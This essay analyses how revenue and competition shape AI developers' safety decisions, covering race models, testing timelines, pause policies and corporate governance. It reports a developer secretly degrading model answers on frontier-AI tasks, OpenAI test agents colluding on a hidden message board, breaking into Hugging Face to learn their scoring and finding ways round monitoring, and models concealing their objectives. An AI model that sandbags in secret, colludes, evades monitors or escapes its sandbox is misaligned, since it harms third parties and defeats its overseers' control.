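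Anthropic also built hidden limits into Fable 5. When someone asked for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, it could make the model less effective without telling the user. The limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026). If they slowed dangerous research, nearly all of the benefit would go to people other than the customer. (They would also hinder anyone using Claude to build a competitor to it.)

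Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course within days after critics objected to the secrecy. Very few customers can have lost anything directly, but customers who know that a model sometimes gives deliberately worse answers can't fully trust their own tests of it. Their interest in reliability worked against a safeguard in this case, but it also favoured honesty about how the model behaves, which is part of safety.

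### The Pentagon's terms

Governments can stop buying from a supplier and also restrict its sales to other customers. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those terms would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's technology. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier's products from defence work, including work by contractors.

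A reasonable argument for the department's position is that elected governments and courts decide what the military may do, and a private supplier that adds its own conditions takes some of that decision for itself. But a supplier doesn't have to sell a product for every legal use, and the law may be slow to address what AI makes possible, such as reading millions of people's messages, which used to require an impractical number of staff.

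The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The most direct commercial loss was fairly small. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation could cost it much more by deterring other customers. Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says customers may delay purchases, choose another supplier or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its total revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6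 billion in the second, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

Forgoing ads would also cost Anthropic roughly half a percent of its revenue, but refusing the Pentagon is stronger evidence that the company will give up money for its principles, because it could estimate the advertising income in advance but couldn't know how far an angry government would go. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still lists disproportionate regulation as a risk of its views on safety.

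In this case the government was the customer and, as the rule predicts, it wanted fewer restrictions. The people it might have watched were not customers, so only a developer willing to lose the sale could protect them. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because it had so many commercial customers. A company that earned a quarter of its revenue from the government would have found refusing much harder.

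### Whether businesses crowd out free users

Business customers and free users also compete for computing capacity. Anthropic was short of it in 2026, when it bought expensive short-term capacity and rationed Fable. Under the launch terms for Fable 5, paid plans included the model only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it. Forrester's summary shows that these terms also applied to companies that paid a fixed fee per employee, so they favoured metered customers over everyone on a flat fee.

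Free users of Claude have less protection when chips are scarce, because they bring in no revenue. In late 2025, Anthropic adjusted their message limits according to demand. This probably means fewer free messages when businesses are busy, but the adjustments don't show whether the demand came from businesses, subscribers or other free users. Outages also provide little evidence. A government order, not a chip shortage, caused every customer to lose Fable in June.

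In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. Moving 5% of the research spending, or $485 million, to serving customers would have increased spending on them by a fifth. If free users get too little capacity, Anthropic's spending on developing its next models is at least as much a cause as demand from its business customers.

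OpenAI's free users are in a better position, because advertisers pay for some of their use. At the pre-holiday rate, a short text chat can earn OpenAI more from ads than a business would pay for the same tokens from GPT-6 Luna. Images and long reasoning use much more computing but don't necessarily bring in more ad revenue. That may be part of why OpenAI kept its limits on free image generation when it lifted the limit on text chats.

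In the longer term, business demand can also increase the capacity available to free users. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and expects business revenue to pay for much of it. Demand from offices should fall at night and at weekends, when Anthropic could run free users' requests on the spare chips at little extra cost.

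## How revenue and competition bear on testing and release

A developer that delays a finished model for more testing loses sales, and its rivals may win over its customers in the meantime. Anthropic's founders accept this pressure because they think a company that cares about safety has to succeed commercially to fund its research, have access to the strongest models and influence the rules. Critics answer that such a company adds to the competition, which makes every developer less careful.

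### The case for selling AI in order to make it safe

The founders' argument depends on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one company builds it. If Anthropic closed, most of its customers would move to OpenAI or Google. But companies make this assumption truer by acting on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so nobody should treat a rival's speed as fixed. Anthropic can fairly reply that OpenAI and Google were building large language models before it existed. That reply was stronger in 2021, when Anthropic was a small newcomer, than it is now that the company has about half of the business market for AI coding.

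The argument also depends on useful safety research being expensive. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, far more than charities could provide. But most of this presumably went into building stronger models, and researchers have learned a good deal about flattery and deception from small models that anyone can download. Anthropic's best answer is that some dangers appear only in the strongest models. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Researchers can't learn much about that from small models. Outside researchers could study the strongest models too, but only if the companies that own them allow it.

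Anthropic has some evidence that success brings influence. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework of tests and safeguards for increasingly capable models, and many other companies based their own frameworks on it. This influence can also do harm, because a company that weakens its framework gives others an excuse to do the same.

Governments have been harder to persuade. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The same month, six companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of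 Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic could say that nobody in Washington would have listened to it without its revenue, which is plausible but hard to test.

Finally, the company has to use its position for safety even when doing so is expensive. A sceptic would expect investors, and staff who own shares, to make that less likely every year. Anthropic can point to its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which risked far more revenue than the contract was worth. However, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares, points out that customers could see and admire the refusal, while hardly anyone outside the company would notice a decision to postpone a training run. The Pentagon dispute is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic restricts its finished models than of whether it would stop building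 a new one.

Some of Anthropic's own researchers think it is making the race worse. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, which most headlines left out. His estimate is a guess, but he knows the company's safety work and has stayed to do it.

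### When rivals cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

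Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and that all of them start at the same safety level. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε:

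- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- It also adds ε to the probability of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they take full precautions. They cut precautions when en is greater than μ, which is more likely if there are many teams, if they hate to lose, or if skimping gains them a lot compared with skill. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

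| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader takes risks when it knows a rival is close. AI companies today are nearest to the last column, where teams know each other's capabilities, because they can test each other's models on the day of release.

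In terms of revenue alone, enmity between AI companies is probably well below 1, because the company in second place still earns billions. But enmity also rises with distrust. A company convinced that only it can handle powerful AI responsibly would mind a rival's success very much. In this model, that gives it a stronger reason to cut its own precautions, even if it is racing because it cares about safety.

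The model describes a single race with one winner, while real companies release a new AI system every few months and can lose customers over a bad one. Gan's newer model adds time and computing power, in which three labs divide their computing between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each wants to get ahead, but all three share the risk of a catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

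Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't measurements. He also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing to capability research. The model is more useful for comparing causes and policies. Labs race partly because each wants to lead and partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan attributes 65% of the gap in risk to competition for the lead, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

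Gan's results both help and hurt Anthropic's case. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. But adding labs increases the total risk in the cases he calculated, so entering the race does harm even if leaving it quietly would do limited good. Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed, which leaves out safety research that other labs can use, the main benefit Anthropic claims for itself.

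Gan also finds that if every lab immediately published its capability research for rivals to use, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. More information increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, because a team learns how strong its rivals are but can't use their technology. Real companies mostly publish benchmark scores and keep their methods secret, which is close to this more dangerous arrangement.

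Two companies may be able to slow down together without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a pair of firms that can race, pause or do anything in between. The firms race when the danger is low, but once it is high enough, only slowing down is stable. In the middle, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Firms that care more about the distant future are more likely to slow down. OpenAI decided to measure its projects by time-discounted revenue, and applying that measure to the speed of its research would push it towards racing.

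People also behave this way in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but increased their own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind drove unsafe development, and that attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain it. An executive watching a rival's launch may well feel the same fear, although the participants weren't running AI companies.

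### The price of a month's delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $5.67 billion a month. Suppose that a new model would increase revenue by 10%. Holding it back for a month then forgoes

$17 billion ÷ 3 × 10% = $0.57 billion

A company that delays a model by three months forgoes $3.4 billion if the model would have added 20% to its revenue. Some of those sales may only be postponed, because a customer who wanted the model in October might still buy it in November.

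The delay costs more if customers leave, which metered contracts make easy. If 2% of Anthropic's revenue went elsewhere for a year, the company would lose another $1.4 billion. Investors may fear a larger loss. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, PitchBook calculated before the share sale that Anthropic's valuation was justified only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If a delay put the company permanently one month behind on that path, it would gain an extra month at today's revenue but lose a month at 2030's, for a net loss of roughly $23 billion to $32 billion. A permanent lag is an extreme assumption, since a company can catch up, but it explains why a shareholder who is paying for growth might object to a delay the company could easily afford from current sales.

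Suppose that a month of testing lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $1 billion, which exceeds the $0.57 billion in forgone revenue, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if Anthropic would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, its own expected saving is $0.25 billion, which is less than the forgone revenue, and a company that considered only its profits would release the model without the delay. The decision also depends on how much the extra month would reveal, which nobody knows in advance, while the lost revenue is much easier to estimate.

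### Computing bills that come due anyway

AI developers often commit years in advance to pay for computing capacity, so delaying a product may not reduce that expense the way it would usually reduce a factory's spending on materials. Some of Anthropic's contracts have take-or-pay terms, which require payment even if the chips go unused.

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ because they count different things. Tully added up seven contracts in the October prospectus and got $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion from the amended prospectus of 10 November, slightly more than the $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment.

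The November totals cover purchase agreements and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. They include leases that haven't started and deals Anthropic signed after the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure came from arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Anthropic may never owe that money. The figure also left out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic will probably spend on capacity without a fixed price.

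The payments also rise after the first year. The second and third rows below are calculated from the totals in the 10 November amendment:

| Period | Commitments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $2.5 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month would not quite cover the first year's payments, even if the company had no other expenses. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to cover the average payments from late 2027 to 2030. That is a modest target for a company that grew 47% in one quarter, but it leaves little time for revenue to stay flat.

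Anthropic could still afford to wait for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share, to raise about $79 billion before fees. If the company stopped developing new models for a year and its revenue stayed flat, its savings would easily cover the shortfall. After that, the computing bill alone would exceed revenue by nearly $50 billion a year. The danger is that revenue would fall if competitors kept improving.

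If Anthropic stopped a training run, it would also still have to pay for the chips. It could use the spare capacity for customers or safety research, so the money wouldn't necessarily be wasted. But managers who have already paid for the chips will find it harder to leave them unused.

Amodei has also said that a developer may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little capacity, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If it has kept to that plan, ordinary shortfalls in growth shouldn't force it to rush a release. But it had too little capacity in the third quarter, and the expensive short-term capacity it bought was a main cause of that quarter's loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

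### Less time for testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released on 16 April 2025. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

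OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. This reasonably explains part of the change, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less investigation. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has written a test for, which experts find by using a model for weeks. With more time, OpenAI might have caught the sycophancy in that month's GPT-4o update, although it also had a warning from its own testers that it chose not to follow.

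Commercial pressure probably explains the short deadlines better than efficiency does. If OpenAI had only become faster at testing, it could have kept some of the saved time for slower investigations. The reports don't show how many problems the shorter tests missed, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of the harm that followed.

The day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

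A good safety argument supports such a clause. If criminals can already get detailed help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects few people and may inconvenience many chemists. But each developer can apply the same reasoning. If one company lowers its safeguards slightly, a second may lower its own by almost as much, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach their dangerous equilibrium through small cuts like these. OpenAI's conditions slow that process, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

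### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly" required it to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes two later revisions. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

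Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. TIME reported that the new policy still provides for delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

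GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and it preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also warned that other companies might follow. Gan's model partly supports Kaplan's argument. In the model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, though it does lead rivals to slow down a little.

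The timing suggests commercial pressure. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors who pay that much expect growth. But it also refused the Pentagon's terms that month, at considerable risk to its revenue, so it wasn't giving up every principle that cost money. Kaplan's explanation is consistent with both commercial and mission-related motives, because a rival that is "blazing ahead" threatens both Anthropic's sales and its influence over how the technology develops.

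A promise to pause if others do would be a fairer test of Anthropic's intentions, since keeping it would put the company at little competitive disadvantage. Anthropic favours coordinated pacing, and in June 2026 its research institute argued that the world should keep the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Such conditional commitments are consistent with Kaplan's safety argument, but a company that wanted to support a pause without losing ground to competitors would also choose them. Anthropic's behaviour when a real agreement is on offer will be better evidence of its intentions.

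Anthropic's own research is making the question more urgent. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. On 10 November, it announced that it had reached the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. It disclosed this eight days before pricing its shares, when it had a commercial reason to keep investors calm. But disclosure was also safer, because securities law penalizes companies that hide important facts from investors.

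### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. It invited vetted organisations to use the model through Project Glasswing, so defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. By June the programme had grown to about two hundred organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic released Fable to the public that month, with guardrails.

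The method used above gives a rough estimate of what this caution cost. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so if a general release would have added 10%, delaying it by two months cost about $0.8 billion, minus whatever the invited organisations paid. That is a lot to give up for a company whose operating profit that quarter was $974 million.

But Anthropic had other reasons to restrict the model. It was short of chips and may not have had enough to serve such a large model to everyone in April. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that exclusive access became part of the model's appeal. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and late May, although its revenue also grew enormously.

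Danger remains the best explanation for how Anthropic restricted access. A company that only wanted to ration scarce chips could have raised the price and sold to the highest bidders, and one that wanted publicity could have held a shorter preview. Choosing customers by whether they defend important systems makes more sense if Anthropic believed its warnings. The programme still favoured large organisations over individuals, and free users got neither model, so a decision that served safety worked against broad access. Withholding a model from customers is also much easier than not building it, because Anthropic could keep using Mythos in its own research while it delayed sales.

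### Monitoring after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

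METR later examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. When the examination began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR also found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI announced in October that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

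Commercial pressure could explain the earlier gap. Monitoring takes computing power and engineers' time, and customers don't see whether a developer watches its training runs. OpenAI may also have underestimated what its agents could do together, since developers had designed most safeguards for models released to customers. The public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

OpenAI's reasons for acting afterwards are clearer. The break-in had harmed another company and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, so its commercial interests now favoured better monitoring. OpenAI also did not have to give up a product to add the safeguard, and it announced Astra on 3 September, within about two months of the attack. The change shows that OpenAI will pay for a safeguard after an embarrassing failure, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long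 delay to prevent one.

### What developers spend on safety research

The claim that commercial success pays for safety research could be checked by looking at how much it pays, but neither OpenAI's audited accounts nor Anthropic's figure for research computing lists safety separately. Gan assumes in his model that a lab at full speed devotes 5% of its computing to safety, but this is not an estimate of what any company spends.

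OpenAI once made a promise that outsiders could try to check. In July 2023 it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on superintelligence alignment. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across the company.

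The team and OpenAI's products competed for the same chips, so commercial pressure is a likely cause. OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted that the team could use so much computing power well, or preferred to have safety researchers work alongside product teams. Either view is defensible, but neither explains why OpenAI announced the 20%.

Safety spending is hard to measure, even for a company that tries to report it honestly. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's models now do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so counting the people on safety teams would miss much of the work. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations. Some of that money may reach independent safety researchers, but the charge doesn't show how much. Developers could at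 least publish the share of research computing that goes to projects with no expected commercial use. That figure would understate their safety effort, but it would be hard to inflate.

Spending more on safety would not necessarily offset the risk of moving quickly. Gan assumes that half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing and that extra computing brings diminishing returns. In his model, raising the share of computing every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% therefore speeds up this learning by only about 60% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1%.

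## Legal structures meant to protect the mission

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures that allow their directors to put the mission ahead of profit. How well these structures protect the mission depends on who can overrule whom, on what grounds, and who can sue if the directors ignore the mission.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | What the directors must serve | Who can enforce this |
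|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a nonprofit, from 2015 | The existing directors | The mission | State attorneys general |
| OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit controlled the company | The mission ahead of profit | State attorneys general, through the nonprofit |
| OpenAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC), since October 2025 | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance of interests on everything else | State attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake |
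| Anthropic as a listed PBC, since November 2026 | A trust picks three, shareholders pick three, and the seventh needs both the trust and a board committee | A balance of interests | Shareholders with a large enough stake, and the trust by replacing directors |

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and can't pay a surplus to investors. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's nonprofit, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

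By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but was controlled by the nonprofit. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also told investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

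The caps did little to change everyday incentives, because an investor far below the cap gains from every extra dollar of profit just as a shareholder does. They mattered if OpenAI became extremely successful. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced them with ordinary shares, of which the foundation holds 26%. Suppose, to simplify, that the caps added up to C and that the company pays out V in total. The nonprofit would have received V − C under the caps, or nothing if V were less than C. With shares it receives 0.26V. The caps would have given it more only if V exceeded C/0.74, or about 1.35C.

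If C were $1 trillion (an invented figure), the nonprofit would get more from shares than under the caps unless payouts exceeded $1.35 trillion. If payouts reached $5 trillion, it would get $1.3 trillion from shares instead of $4 trillion under the caps. The nonprofit gained a more certain income but gave up most of the money that the caps would have reserved for the public if OpenAI had transformed the economy.

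### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this alone, and no investor had a vote. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

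The dismissal was a good test of whether a nonprofit board could make a decision that investors and staff opposed, and the board lost. It was not a clear test of safety against money. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review found that the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Gioino, however, mentions reports that safety was part of the reason.

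Employees had a lot of money at stake. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without Altman and most of its staff. Many probably also thought the board had treated him unfairly, since it explained so little. A convincing explanation might have persuaded more of them to stay. But the board's legal power to dismiss people didn't allow it to keep the researchers, on whom most of the company's value depended.

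### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Both agreed not to object to the new structure on conditions that appear in the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

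- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of that board.
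- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move out of the state.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes with California, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The rule on safety is unusually strong. If a three-month delay would cost shareholders billions, the directors are not allowed to count that loss as a reason to release the model. But they still have to decide what serves the mission, and a director could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that revenue from the release would pay for safety research.

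The rule also doesn't cover most conflicts over free access. A sycophantic model might count as a safety issue, but a tighter message limit or a new ad format probably wouldn't. On those matters, the directors only have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

California gets notice of a major change but no automatic veto, so Bonta's office would have to go to court to stop one. The office can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the office every quarter. This is more supervision than most companies face, though its effectiveness depends on how much attention two elected officials give to one company among many.

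The foundation's independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is better than earlier proposals, but that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. Delaware also gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and another is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

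Even directors who serve only the foundation have a financial reason to hesitate before halting a release. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, which made the foundation's 26% stake worth $130 billion. If a halt lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on medicine or safety research.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's point. The foundation also has a secondary role in day-to-day decisions. Staff assess a new model and recommend safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. For the foundation to intervene, its committee has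 to learn of a problem and step in.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued over its change from a charity into a business. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

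The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, but the case shows how hard such promises are to enforce when an organization changes gradually. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, began charging for ChatGPT in 2023 and became a PBC in 2025. A donor who sues over an early step may seem to be overreacting, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is obvious.

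### What a public benefit corporation must do

Because a PBC's directors must balance profit against other interests, they have more freedom than directors of an ordinary company, most clearly when someone offers to buy the business. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's sale in 2022. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that a PBC's directors could have weighed that concern against the price.

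The duty allows directors to do much more for the mission than it requires. Under Delaware law, they satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the mission is supposed to help merely because the mission mentions those people. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Anthropic concedes that the PBC form makes it legal for directors to balance public interests with profit but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

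Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 400 people with $5,000 each could bring a case, though winning it would be harder.

### Who could sue over a delay or a free tier

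Suppose that Anthropic's board delays a model for three months at a cost of $3.4 billion, or that OpenAI's board keeps a free tier that loses $3.7 billion a year. A shareholder could complain that the directors had neglected profit, but they would have a good defence if they had studied the question and recorded their reasons. (Directors of an ordinary company might win too, by arguing that caution or free users would pay off in the long run. A PBC's directors don't have to make that argument.)

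Now suppose that the boards do the opposite, releasing the model at once and closing the free tier:

| Who objects | Over the early release | Over closing the free tier |
|---|---|---|
| A free user | Could sue if the model harmed them or the company had misled them | Has no claim to free service unless the company had promised it |
| Someone who doesn't use the model | Could sue if it harmed them | Has no claim |
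| Shareholders with $2 million of shares | Could sue, but would probably lose if the board had weighed the risks | Could sue, but would probably lose if the board had weighed access against cost |
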